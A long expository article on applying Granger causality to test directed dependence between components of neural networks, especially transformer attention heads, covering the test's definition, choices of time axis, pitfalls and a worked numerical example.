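# Granger causality as a test of directed dependence between neural network components

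## What the test asks

Granger causality is a statistical test of whether the past of one time series helps to predict another. The econometrician Clive Granger proposed it in 1969 for economic data. Neuroscientists later applied it to brain recordings, and a few researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks. In a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, it can be used to test for dependence between heads, which are small parts of the network that work side by side. If the past outputs of head A help predict the next output of head B, beyond what B's own past already provides, then A "Granger-causes" B, and the two form a Granger-causal link.

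Because the test accounts for B's own past, the outputs of A and B can rise and fall together without the test finding much of a link. For example, if both heads give large outputs throughout any passage of French and small ones elsewhere, A's past is almost useless for predicting B, because B's last output already shows that the passage is in French. The test does find a link if A gives a large output at every opening quotation mark and B gives one a step later, since A's past helps predict B's jump and B's own past does not. It cannot determine whether B actually uses A's output or whether both heads respond to the quotation mark separately, B with a longer delay.

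### The parts of a network

An artificial neural network computes an output from an input using units arranged in layers. A unit is the network's smallest part. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight set in training, adds the results, applies a simple function and passes on a single number. Each layer works on the output of earlier layers. In a recurrent network, some connections also run back, so a unit's output at one step feeds into the next step. Recording that output over successive steps gives an ordinary time series.

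A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the sequence, it keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Layers of attention heads alternate with feed-forward layers, and each head or feed-forward layer adds its result to the stream at the position it is processing. In a model that generates text, an attention head uses information from the current and earlier positions, while a feed-forward layer uses only the current position.

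Within one pass through the network, head A's output can reach head B only if A is in a lower layer, since heads in the same layer work in parallel. Even then, it reaches B only as one term in a sum that also includes contributions from the input text and every other earlier component.

A component is any part of a network whose output a researcher can record, such as a unit, an attention head, a layer's output, or a learned feature (a pattern in the activations identified by a separate procedure). Its activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input at a given step. The source is the component whose past activations the researcher tests as predictors, and the target is the component whose future activations the researcher wants to predict. The target's own history is its past activations.

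Granger's test requires only observed activations, which researchers record while the network runs undisturbed. It does not require them to intervene by overwriting an activation during the run and looking at what changes downstream.

### Granger's definition

In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, Granger (1969) considered how to tell whether one of two related economic series drives the other or each drives the other. Earlier work had mostly looked for causes in systems of simultaneous equations, where the order of events in time played a minor role. Granger made time order central and relied on two principles. The first is that the future cannot cause the past, so a cause must precede its effect. The second is that the past of a cause contains information about the effect that none of the other series used for prediction contains.

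The formal definition turns both principles into a comparison of errors. Let $U$ stand for all the information in the universe up to the previous step, and $U - A$ for the same information without series A. Predict B as well as possible from each. Then A causes B if

$$\sigma^2(B \mid U) < \sigma^2(B \mid U - A),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction error, which for an unbiased predictor is the average squared miss. If the inequality also holds with A and B swapped, Granger speaks of feedback.

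This is a strict requirement. If other series in the universe carried the same information as A's past, removing A would not worsen the prediction, and A would fail the test. Nobody can check every other series, and Granger called the use of $U$ the "one completely unreal aspect" of his definitions. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in their memoir *Clive Granger*, explain in statistical terms that a researcher would have to know the joint distribution of all possible variables, both with and without the ones under test.

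Granger's solution was to replace $U$ with a specified set of series, $D$. When $D$ contains only A and B, the test is whether the pasts of A and B together predict B with a smaller error than B's past alone. Researchers usually test this by comparing two regressions. The restricted model predicts the target, B, from its own past, and the full model adds the past of the source, A. If the full model predicts better by a margin that chance would seldom produce, the researcher reports a link from A to B.

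For the rest of the paper, Granger used the word causality to mean this version, "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". "Linear" means that the predictors are weighted sums, so the test can miss nonlinear dependence. "In mean" means that the test measures prediction by error variance, so it would miss a source that changed only the target's spread and not its expected value. "With respect to a specified set D" means that a link can appear or vanish when the researcher changes which variables are in the set.

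A small example from the same paper shows how. Suppose a series C drives B with a delay of one step, and two other series, Y and Z, are noisy copies of C. When Y and Z are tested separately against B, each appears to be a cause, although neither influences B. They only carry information about C, and both apparent causes disappear once the test includes C. The same error can occur among heads in a transformer if C is an early head and Y and Z are later heads that repeat its output.

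A researcher with access to a network's internals can in principle record every activation in it, which an economist can never do for a whole economy. Even so, Granger's original definition, with $U$ intact, does not apply to the network, because he also says that his theory is "not relevant for nonstochastic variables", that is, for series with no element of chance.

Granger gave the example of two series that grow by a fixed amount at every step. The past of either one predicts the other exactly, so the test cannot determine whether one causes the other. An ordinary trained transformer raises a similar problem, because its weights are fixed and its input text fully determines its activations. The text up to a given token is enough to compute A's output at that token, so if $U$ includes the text, removing A's past removes no information. The best possible predictor of B does equally well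 without A's past. Read strictly, the 1969 definition therefore implies that no head Granger-causes any other.

In a deterministic network, therefore, the test can find links only because the researcher leaves information out of the short list $D$. Chance comes from the variety of the input texts and from everything missing from the list, and any reported link is relative to those omissions. A network whose units receive random noise at each step is closer to the situation Granger had in mind, because no other series contains the noise that enters a unit until that unit passes it on.

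In 1980, Granger restated the definition in terms of probabilities instead of error variances. *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy* (Maziarz, 2015) quotes this version, in which A causes B if, given B's own past and other available information, also knowing A's past changes the probability of B. The new definition is broader because it also covers a source that changes only the spread of the target.

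*Testing for Causality* (1980, reprinted in 2001) opens with a thought experiment about the warning that correlation does not show causation. Suppose the universe contains only two variables, X and Y, which are strongly correlated, and a reliable authority reveals that X does not cause Y. The correlation may then persuade someone that Y causes X. The extra knowledge about direction justifies this inference, and Granger's scheme gets that knowledge from the order of events in time.

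The same paper recommends fitting the models on one stretch of data and comparing their predictions on a later stretch. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, Granger was disappointed that people mainly ran the test on the data they had used for fitting. Economists could cite short records as a reason, but that reason is weak for a network, since researchers can get new activations just by running it on new text.

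### From economics to transformer heads

Ding, Chen and Bressler (2006), in *Granger Causality*, trace the idea behind the test to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who suggested that one series has a causal influence on another if knowing the first improves the prediction of the second. Wiener offered no practical way to test this, and Granger later supplied one with linear regression.

Granger causality was useful to neuroscientists, who record from many sites in the brain at once, because their standard measures of association are symmetric and cannot show which way an influence runs. For example, if site A is coherent with site B (roughly, correlated with it at a given frequency), then B is equally coherent with A. Ding and colleagues explained the regression method for neuroscientists, checked it on simulated series whose true influences they knew, and applied it to electrical recordings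 from the cortex of monkeys performing a visuomotor task, which links sight to movement.

Artificial networks entered this research as models of the brain. In 2005 the neuroscientist Anil Seth published *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior*, which applied an extended form of Granger causality to simulated networks. The networks had been optimised to keep a target in view by steering a simulated head and eye. Seth wanted to see how influences among the units change with behaviour. He wanted to keep the network intact for this because removing a unit may alter the behaviour being studied. He also compared the analysis with the effects of removing units and reported that it could predict them.

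In *Distinguishing causal interactions in neural populations*, Seth and Gerald Edelman extended the approach to Darwin X, a "brain-based device" whose simulated neurons can be recorded precisely while it behaves. They used Granger causality to pick out the interactions that mattered for a particular output, and named that subset the causal core.

There are far fewer sources on applying the test to transformers. The website Mechanistic Validity catalogues ways to check claims about circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task inside a network. It is meant to organise existing measurement methods by what each can support, and offers no new ones. Its taxonomy page is dated 16 May 2026. It is unclear who maintains the site, and its entry on Granger causality has no named author, so it is best read as an anonymous technical reference.

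That entry, Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality*, covers nearly the same question as the one about heads A and B, but with network depth in place of time. The question is whether a component's activation at an earlier layer improves the prediction of a later component, beyond what the later component's own history provides. The entry recommends the method because it needs only recorded activations and so takes little compute, but warns that such a link does not establish a causal mechanism. For testing whether a circuit needs a component, Mechanistic Validity's companion page *D — How to Choose an Instrument* suggests ablation, an intervention that replaces the component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input.

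The entry gives the formula and a guide to interpreting possible outcomes, but it reports no heads tested, no F-statistics (the numbers used to judge the improvement) and no comparison with interventions. The one script it lists does not run the two-regression test. It measures how natural variation in one component predicts variation in later ones, which the entry describes as a nonparametric analogue of Granger causality. No published study appears to have run the full test between the attention heads of a transformer, so any claim about how it would behave there rests on the mathematics and on experiments with simulated and recurrent networks.

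### Two subjects with similar names

Most papers that mention both neural networks and Granger causality use the network as a tool to analyze series from outside it, such as prices, weather or brain signals. A network can capture dependence that a linear regression misses. For example, in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021) train a network to predict several interacting series, then read from it which series Granger-cause which and whether each influence is positive or negative. On simulated data, their method found the links as well as strong competitors did and was better at finding the signs. A researcher could apply the method to another network's activations, but that is not the paper's subject, and the results on simulated series are little evidence of how well it would work on attention heads.

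In the other neighbouring subject, the time series is a language model's text. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, equates next-token prediction with Granger causal inference as part of a mathematical theory of language models. Such a model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so there is a sense in which a prompt Granger-causes the text that follows. Bai concludes from this that next-token prediction rests on statistical inference over time and falls short of genuine logical reasoning. The source in this argument is the earlier text and the target is the later text. The argument would hold equally for two models with quite different internals, so it cannot show whether head B depends on head A.

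## Choosing the components and what counts as time

Granger's test predicts a target partly from its own past, so it needs repeated measurements of the same quantity in a fixed order. Economic series meet this requirement easily, since a price has a value every month. In a neural network, the researcher has to choose what counts as a time step. For a recurrent network, the natural choice is the update step. In a transformer, time can be either the token axis, which runs along successive positions in the text, or the depth axis, which runs through successive layers.

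The same rule must also connect past and present throughout the series. Barnett and Seth (2019), in *Inferring the temporal structure of directed functional connectivity in neural systems*, write the standard model as

$$u_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} A_k u_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $u_t$ lists the values of all the recorded series at step $t$, $k$ is the lag (the number of steps back), $A_k$ is a matrix of coefficients and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part that the past does not predict. The coefficients depend on the lag but not on $t$, so a change in the source three steps ago has the same expected effect at step 10 as at step 1,000. The model therefore assumes stationarity, meaning that the average, the variance and the correlation at each lag stay the same over time.

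### Steps of a recurrent or simulated network

In a recurrent network, time is the actual sequence of updates, and the same unit, with the same weights, produces an output at each one. Because some connections feed back, a unit's past activations can cause its present activation as well as predict it. Seth and Edelman studied simulated networks of this kind.

The researcher must also decide how often to record. Economists have long known, as Barnett and Seth note, that sampling a process too coarsely can create false links and hide real ones. Suppose unit A feeds unit C and C feeds unit B, each connection takes one update, and A has no direct connection to B. A's output at update 8 reaches C at update 9 and B at update 10. If the researcher records every update and includes C's past in both models, they will correctly find that A's past adds nothing to the prediction of B. But if they record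 only the even-numbered updates, they have no value for C at update 9, and C's value at update 8 does not yet reflect A's output at update 8. A's past then improves the prediction of B even with C in the regression, so the chain looks like a direct connection. In a simulated network, the researcher can avoid this by saving every update.

The models must also include enough past steps. In a five-variable simulation by Barnett and Seth, the connections act at lags of 4 to 20 steps. A lag order of ten (ten past steps in each model) would leave out the two connections that act at 11 and 20 steps.

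A recurrent network with several layers usually computes them in order within each update, so a unit in the first layer can affect a unit in the second during the same update. A test that starts at lag one omits that influence. Much of the influence between components in a transformer is of this kind.

### The token axis

When a transformer processes a text of 1,000 tokens, each attention head uses the same weights to produce an output at every position, so its 1,000 outputs form a genuine series.

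The architecture limits which series can influence which. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe a transformer with three equations:

$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}, \qquad a_t^{l} = \mathrm{Attn}(z_{\le t}^{l-1}), \qquad m_t^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}(z_t^{l-1}).$$

Here $z_t^l$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a_t^l$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_t^l$ is the output of its feed-forward layer (MLP). The subscript $\le t$ expresses the causal mask, which stops a head from using later positions. The superscript $l-1$ means that both outputs depend only on lower layers.

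A source at layer $l$ and position $s$ can therefore influence a target at layer $l'$ and position $t$ only if the source is in a lower layer ($l < l'$) and at the same position or an earlier one ($s \le t$). In many transformers, including the kind that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, the feed-forward layer also receives the output of the attention heads just before it. The rule still holds if one counts attention and feed-forward layers separately, in the order they run.

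The kind of target also matters, because a source at an earlier position can affect an attention head directly but can affect a feed-forward layer only if a head in between moves the information to the target's position.

Because of these limits, a head's past output never acts on its present output in a standard transformer. The output at one token goes into the stream above that head, where the same head cannot use it at later tokens. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a weakness and proposes a design in which a layer's past output can return to it. Even in a standard transformer, a head's past output is a useful predictor of its present output, because it reflects things that change slowly in the text, such as the language or the topic.

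Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much such histories help reconstruct a model's residual stream. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break the stream into a large set of learned features, on one layer each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They reconstructed the stream at each token from the features active at that token, then added a weighted contribution from the same features' activations some tokens earlier and measured how much of the remaining error this removed on held-out text. Past activations removed part of the error, but less as the lag grew. The benefit disappeared when the past activations came from shuffled text, made by joining sentences from different documents.

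This may be the closest published work has come to a Granger test along the token axis, but the comparison differs from Granger's. The baseline uses the features' present activations instead of their past ones, and each feature's past can contribute only along that feature's own direction. The result is good evidence that features have informative histories, but it provides no evidence about whether one feature's past predicts another.

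Lags are also less regular in text than in a recurrent network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a head can pick out an earlier token by its content and copy information from it, however many tokens lie in between. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) analyses a construction in which attention uses the sequence so far to weigh a lag of one token against a lag of three. A regression has one fixed coefficient for each lag. If B uses A's output from two tokens back in one sentence and from nine back in the next, the fit spreads the dependence thinly over many coefficients, and the test may miss it.

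### Influence at the same position

A lower layer can affect a higher one at the same token, so much of the influence between components has a lag of zero. The usual Granger test misses this influence because it starts at lag one.

Suppose A is in a lower layer than B, A's output varies independently from token to token with variance 1, and

$$B_t = 0.8\,A_t + n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is independent noise with variance 0.36. B's variance is then $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Neither A's past nor B's past says anything about $B_t$, so the restricted and full models both have an error variance of 1, and the test finds no link. If the full model also includes $A_t$, the error variance falls to 0.36. The ordinary test has missed a source that accounts for 64% of the target's variance.

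To include this influence, the researcher starts the source's sum at zero:

$$\text{restricted:}\quad B_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k B_{t-k} + e_t$$

$$\text{full:}\quad B_t = c' + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b'_k B_{t-k} + \sum_{k=0}^{p} a_k A_{t-k} + e'_t$$

Here $p$ is the lag order, and $e_t$ and $e'_t$ are the residuals, the parts of B's activation that the fitted models fail to predict.

Economists leave out the $k=0$ term because when two prices move in the same month, the data do not show which moved first. In a transformer, the order of computation is known. If head A is in a lower layer than head B, A finishes before B begins, so $B_t$ cannot affect $A_t$, and a test of A's influence on B can include the $k=0$ term. The term should be left out when both heads are in the same layer or the source is in the higher one, because the source then cannot affect the target at the same $t$.

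The architecture fixes only the direction, and $A_t$ may predict $B_t$ simply because both heads respond to the same current token. To estimate how much of a link comes from the same position, a researcher could adapt the single-lag test that Barnett and Seth define for lags of one or more. The test removes one lag of the source from the full model and leaves the others in. Here it would remove the $k=0$ term.

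All of this assumes that the model is processing supplied text. In free generation, the model's last layers determine the probabilities for the next token, the program samples one, and that token becomes the input at the next position. A head near the top can therefore influence a head near the bottom one token later. This cannot happen with supplied text, although late layers may still predict early ones because their activations contain information about the next word. Results from generated and supplied text therefore need separate analysis. Sampling also adds some of the randomness that Granger's definition requires, since earlier activations do not fully determine which token the program samples.

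### The depth axis

The researcher can fix a position in the text, often the last one, and treat the layers as time steps. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, did this with the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. For 1,000 inputs, they recorded the stream at two points in each of the model's 32 layers, which gave 64 steps. Most of the stream's 4,096 coordinates correlated strongly from one step to the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They described the stream as a whole and did not test links between heads.

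For heads, Mechanistic Validity turns its question into a formula. Write $h_{i,\ell}$ for the activation of head number $i$ in layer $\ell$, and suppose that the target is head number $j$, $k$ layers above the source. The test reports a link if

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_{j,\ell+k} \mid h_{j,\ell+k-1},\, h_{i,\ell}) < \mathrm{Var}(h_{j,\ell+k} \mid h_{j,\ell+k-1}),$$

where the variances are across a corpus of inputs. The right side is the variance left in the target once one knows "head $j$ one layer earlier", and the left side is what remains when one also knows the source.

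But a head exists at only one layer. Suppose the source is head 2 of layer 4 and the target is head 7 of layer 7. The formula then uses head 7 of layer 6 as the target's own history, although that head has the same number as the target but different weights. Even the number is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work independently and add their results to the stream, so their order does not matter. Swapping heads 7 and 1 of layer 6, weights included, would leave the model's outputs unchanged, but it would replace the target's supposed history with a different series and could turn a link into a null result.

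The formula describes a regression of the target on the source and one arbitrary head from the layer below the target. If $k=1$, that head is in the source's own layer. If $k$ is larger, the head lies between the source and the target and may pass on the source's influence, in which case including it can hide a real dependence.

Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* has the same difficulty, because it states the comparison in terms of information but again conditions on the target's "own earlier state". Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* avoids this difficulty by conditioning on every other component that could influence the target. That is a coherent test of conditional dependence, but it doesn't use the target's past, so it tests something different from Granger causality.

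The catalogue's script does not settle what counts as time. According to Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation*, the script scores each pair either from gradients or from how well the source alone predicts the target, with no term for history. The A07 page describes the same script as an estimate of conditional mutual information, repeated on random subsamples of the data.

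#### Substitutes for own history

A better approach is to use something that exists at every layer, and the residual stream is the obvious candidate. Both models could include the stream at the target's position, taken just before the source's layer. The test then checks whether the source's output adds anything to what was already there. Heads mainly move information between positions, so a link would often reflect what the source brought in from earlier tokens. The stream just before the target's layer is a poor choice because it already contains the source's output as one term in its sum.

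Another option is a projection of the stream. Luo and colleagues measure how strongly a feature is present at each token by projecting the stream onto the feature's direction, which gives a single number. A researcher could make the same measurement at each layer. If $d$ is the direction in which the target's output varies most, let $y^{l} = d \cdot z^{l}$. From the equation for the stream,

$$y^{l} = y^{l-1} + d \cdot a^{l} + d \cdot m^{l}.$$

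This is a single quantity with a value at every depth, and its earlier values carry over into later ones because whatever a component adds to the stream stays there until a later component cancels it.

However, the projection changes the target from the output of head B to the amount of a certain signal in the stream, whichever component put it there. If the source writes along $d$, part of the link is arithmetic, because the source's output is one of the terms that make up $y$. The researcher can exclude that part by taking the history from a point above the source's layer. A link then means that the source predicts what later layers add.

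*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that a linear map from one layer's representation to the next fits almost perfectly. If the residual stream serves as the target's own history, the restricted model could therefore leave very little variance unexplained, and adding even an important source would reduce the error by only a small absolute amount.

#### A sample of inputs

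Whatever is used as a component's own history, one input gives only one value per layer, and each layer has different weights. Pooling the layers in a single regression would assume that the same relationship holds between every layer and the next. It would also assume stationarity, but Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations in the residual stream grow with depth. Each pair of layers therefore needs its own regression, with many inputs as the sample, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs.

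Treating layer order as time and separate texts as samples has the advantage that separately drawn texts are independent of each other, unlike successive tokens. The drawback is that there are no repeated observations over time. The regression compares inputs, and the claim about direction comes entirely from the order of the layers, so it is reasonable to doubt whether the result should be called Granger causality.

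The name "Granger causality" fits better in a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that the same attention head operates on every pass, so the head has a history across depth. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) writes the model as a true recurrence, $z^{r+1} = F_\theta(z^r; x)$, where $r$ counts the passes, $x$ is the input and $F_\theta$ is the same function on every pass.

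These histories can be short. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) found that in many of the looped models it examined, each layer in the loop settles to a fixed point, and the attention heads' behaviour settles with it. Once a head repeats the same output on every pass, its own past predicts it perfectly, so no source can improve the prediction. The useful passes also differ between tokens. In experiments on the looped model Huginn, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* found that later tokens could settle before earlier ones, with only a weak correlation (0.14) between a token's position and the pass at which it settled.

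### Reducing a vector to a few numbers

A head's output is a vector, and according to Elhage and colleagues, heads often work in 64 or 128 dimensions. To apply Granger's test to vectors, Barnett and Seth replace the error variance with the determinant of the residuals' covariance matrix, which measures the overall spread of the errors as a single number. With 64 dimensions in both source and target and five lags, however, the full model has $5 \times 64 \times 64 = 20{,}480$ more coefficients than the restricted one, so most researchers will want to reduce the number of dimensions first.

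The length of a component's output vector is the simplest summary, but it discards direction. If component A outputs one vector for "singular" and another of equal length for "plural", the length stays constant and the test detects no dependence. A single coordinate of the residual stream is also a questionable choice, because rotating the whole stream, and the weights with it, would not change what the model does. A projection onto a chosen direction keeps the sign and size of a signal along that direction, but the researcher needs a reason for choosing it.

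Principal components are the directions along which the recorded activations vary most. Fernando and Guitchounts reduced the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream to two principal components to follow its path through the layers. For a test of dependence, though, these directions may be the wrong ones. Suppose 99% of the variance in A's output lies along one direction and 1% along another, and B responds only to the second. A test that keeps only the first principal component will miss B's dependence on A and return a false null.

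This concern is realistic because heads can communicate through a small part of the available space. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for finding the low-dimensional features that heads write into tokens and read from them. Elhage and colleagues multiply an earlier component's output weights by a later component's input weights to measure how strongly the later one picks up what the earlier one wrote. Before looking at any test results, a researcher could select the directions in A's output that B picks up most strongly.

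Reducing the target's dimensions can cause the opposite error, a false positive. If the regression includes only one component of B's past, and A's past reflects some of the rest, adding A will improve the prediction by supplying missing information about B's own history. It is safer to keep more dimensions of B's past than of its present.

### Stationarity over a text

When time is token position, all the positions in a text usually go into one regression, which assumes that a component behaves the same way at token 20 as at token 2,000. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that this assumption failed in two language models. The correlation between an activation and one a fixed number of tokens earlier changed with position. The activations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe them, rose steadily through the text. Both measures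 stayed nearly constant in an artificial stationary series built for comparison.

They also report that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation in the stream. A regression would predict less of that variance, because their method fits the past to each activation separately, with that activation already known.

The change may last longer in deeper layers. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of a model's activations, a measure of how much information they contain. The entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which happened later in deeper layers. A source in a low layer may therefore have stabilised while its target in a higher layer is still changing.

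Ignoring position can produce false links. Suppose A and B both drift upwards over the course of a text, each with its own independent noise. B's past gives a noisy estimate of how far the drift has gone. Adding A's past makes that estimate more accurate, so it improves the prediction of B even though neither component affects the other.

Subtracting each component's average at each position, computed across many texts, removes drift in the average. It doesn't remove changes in correlation, but the researcher can handle those by fitting separate regressions to early and late stretches of text. A more thorough remedy is to run the network on thousands of texts and fit the regression at a single position, using the texts as the sample. The components' statistics then don't have to stay constant along the text.

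The first token needs separate treatment. At position one, the causal mask lets a head attend only to that position, whatever the token is. Many models also begin every text with the same special marker, so each component has the same activation there in every text. If A's activation at the marker is far outside its usual range, it reveals that the next token is the second one. If B behaves unusually at the second token, A's past will predict this, and the test may report a link that exists nowhere else in the text. Dropping the first few tokens, both as targets and as predictors, avoids the problem.

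When a researcher joins many texts into one long sequence, the regression predicts targets just after each document boundary from activations in another document. The shuffled text in the experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that such activations are poor predictors, so including them weakens the measured strength of real links. It can also create false links. If A responds to the marker at the end of a document and B to the opening words of the next, A's past predicts B at every boundary. The solution is to take all the lags for a given target from that target's document.

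### The three choices compared

| | Recurrent steps | Token axis | Depth axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What repeats | The same unit at every update | The same head or layer at every position | The residual stream; a head repeats only in a looped model |
| Own history | Past outputs, which can feed back into the target | Outputs at earlier tokens, which predict the target but do not act on it | None for an ordinary head; the stream or a projection of it can stand in |
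| Sample for one regression | Many updates | Many positions, usually from many texts | Many inputs, for one pair of layers |
| Possible influence | Whatever the wiring allows | Lower layer to higher, at the same or a later position; in free generation, also late layers to early ones through the sampled token | Lower layer to higher |
| Lag-zero term | Needed if layers update in order within a step | Needed if the source is in a lower layer | Not needed, since source and target are at different depths |
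| Likely mistake | Skipping updates | Ignoring position, document boundaries or the first token | Using a different head as the target's history |

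## Fitting the two autoregressive models and comparing their residuals

Once a researcher has chosen the components and the time axis, the data for one pair are two series of numbers: the source's activations, $x_t$, and the target's, $y_t$. The researcher then fits the restricted and full models. Both are autoregressive, which means that they predict a series from earlier values:

$$\text{restricted:}\quad y_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k\, y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

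$$\text{full:}\quad y_t = c' + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b'_k\, y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x_{t-k} + \varepsilon'_t$$

Here $p$ is the lag order, $c$ and $c'$ are constants, and $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon'_t$ are the residuals. If the source is in a lower layer of a transformer than the target, the sum over its lags should start at $k=0$, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

Researchers usually estimate the coefficients by least squares, which selects the values that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. Put the predictors for each step into one row of a matrix $Z$ and the target's values into a column $Y$. The solution, which Parra, Nentwich and colleagues (2024) write out for models of this kind in *VARX Granger Analysis*, is

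$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top Y.$$

Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every predictor in the model. If a predictor were still correlated with the residuals, a small change to its coefficient would reduce the squared error further.

The first $p$ steps of a text lack a complete history, so they cannot be used as targets. Short texts can still work if there are many of them. Ding and colleagues averaged the covariances over repeated trials of the same experiment, and note that each trial then needs to be only one step longer than the lag order. In one simulation, they fitted a model with five lags to 500 recordings of ten steps each.

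The residual variance of each model is its mean squared residual, $\hat\sigma^2_r$ for the restricted model and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ for the full one. The usual measure of a link's size, which the econometrician John Geweke proposed in 1982, is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$F_{x \to y} = \ln \frac{\hat\sigma^2_r}{\hat\sigma^2_f}.$$

The size is zero when the source's past does not improve the prediction, and 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) when it halves the error variance. Parra and colleagues convert the size to a proportion, $1 - e^{-F}$, which is the share of the restricted model's error variance that the source's past removes.

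The size of the Granger causality is never negative if the researcher fits both models by least squares to the same steps and measures the errors on those steps. Setting every $a_k$ to zero turns the full model into the restricted one, so the full model's least-squares error can't be larger than the restricted model's. The size can be negative if the researcher uses different steps for each model, corrects each variance for the model's number of coefficients, or measures the errors on new data.

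### An example with two units

Consider two units in a recurrent network that receives random noise at every step:

$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad y_t = 0.6\,y_{t-1} + 0.4\,x_{t-1} + u_t.$$

The noise terms $e_t$ and $u_t$ are independent, and each has variance 1. Unit $x$ feeds unit $y$, with no connection back. Since the equations are given, we can use algebra to calculate the values that least squares would approach in a very long recording.

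The series are stationary, so each variance and covariance is the same at step $t$ as at step $t-1$. Squaring or multiplying the equations and taking averages gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{var}(x) &= 0.25\,\mathrm{var}(x) + 1 &&\Rightarrow\ \mathrm{var}(x) = 1.3333\\
\mathrm{cov}(x,y) &= 0.30\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y) + 0.20\,\mathrm{var}(x) &&\Rightarrow\ \mathrm{cov}(x,y) = 0.3810\\
\mathrm{var}(y) &= 0.36\,\mathrm{var}(y) + 0.16\,\mathrm{var}(x) + 0.48\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y) + 1 &&\Rightarrow\ \mathrm{var}(y) = 2.1815\\
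\mathrm{cov}(y_t, y_{t-1}) &= 0.6\,\mathrm{var}(y) + 0.4\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y) &&= 1.4613
\end{aligned}
$$

With one lag, the restricted model's coefficient is $1.4613 / 2.1815 = 0.670$, and its residual variance is

$$\sigma^2_r = 2.1815 - \frac{1.4613^2}{2.1815} = 1.203.$$

The coefficient is larger than the true 0.6 because $y_{t-1}$ is weakly correlated with $x_{t-1}$, so its coefficient in the restricted model also includes part of the effect of $x_{t-1}$.

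The full model also needs the covariance of $y_t$ with $x_{t-1}$, which is $0.6(0.3810) + 0.4(1.3333) = 0.7619$. Its coefficients solve

$$
\begin{aligned}
2.1815\,b' + 0.3810\,a &= 1.4613\\
0.3810\,b' + 1.3333\,a &= 0.7619
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is $b' = 0.6$ and $a = 0.4$, the true weights. Only the noise $u_t$ is left, so the residual variance is 1. The size of the link is $\ln(1.203/1) = 0.185$, so including the source's past reduces the error variance by about 17%.

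In the reverse direction, $x$ is the target and $y$ the source. The covariance of $x_t$ with $y_{t-1}$ is 0.1905, so $y$'s past has some value as a predictor of $x$ when used alone. Once $x$'s own past is in the model, that value disappears. If $\alpha$ is the coefficient on $x_{t-1}$ and $\beta$ the one on $y_{t-1}$, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
1.3333\,\alpha + 0.3810\,\beta &= 0.6667\\
0.3810\,\alpha + 2.1815\,\beta &= 0.1905
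\end{aligned}
$$

and the solution is $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$. Both models leave a residual variance of 1, and the size is $\ln 1 = 0$. In a real recording the estimate of $\beta$ would be slightly off zero and the size slightly above it, so the researcher needs a significance test to separate a small link from chance.

### Vector activations

For a vector target, Geweke's measure compares the determinants of the two models' residual covariance matrices, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_f$:

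$$F_{x \to y} = \ln \frac{|\Sigma_r|}{|\Sigma_f|}.$$

If the residuals in different coordinates are uncorrelated, the determinant of their covariance matrix is the product of their variances. A simpler alternative is the trace, which is the sum of the variances. The same least-squares coefficients minimise both, so a Granger causality measure based on either cannot be negative on the data used to fit the models. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) compares the two and favours the determinant, partly because the resulting measure does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the target.

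Suppose a target has two coordinates whose residuals are uncorrelated. The source's past cuts the first coordinate's error variance from 2 to 1 and leaves the second at 1. The determinant falls from 2 to 1, for a size of 0.69, and the trace falls from 3 to 2, for a size of 0.41. Multiplying the second coordinate by ten raises its error variance to 100. The determinant version is still 0.69, but the trace version drops to 0.01. This is a good reason to use determinants for network activations, whose scale is often arbitrary. Doubling a component's output and halving the weights applied to it would leave the rest of the network unchanged.

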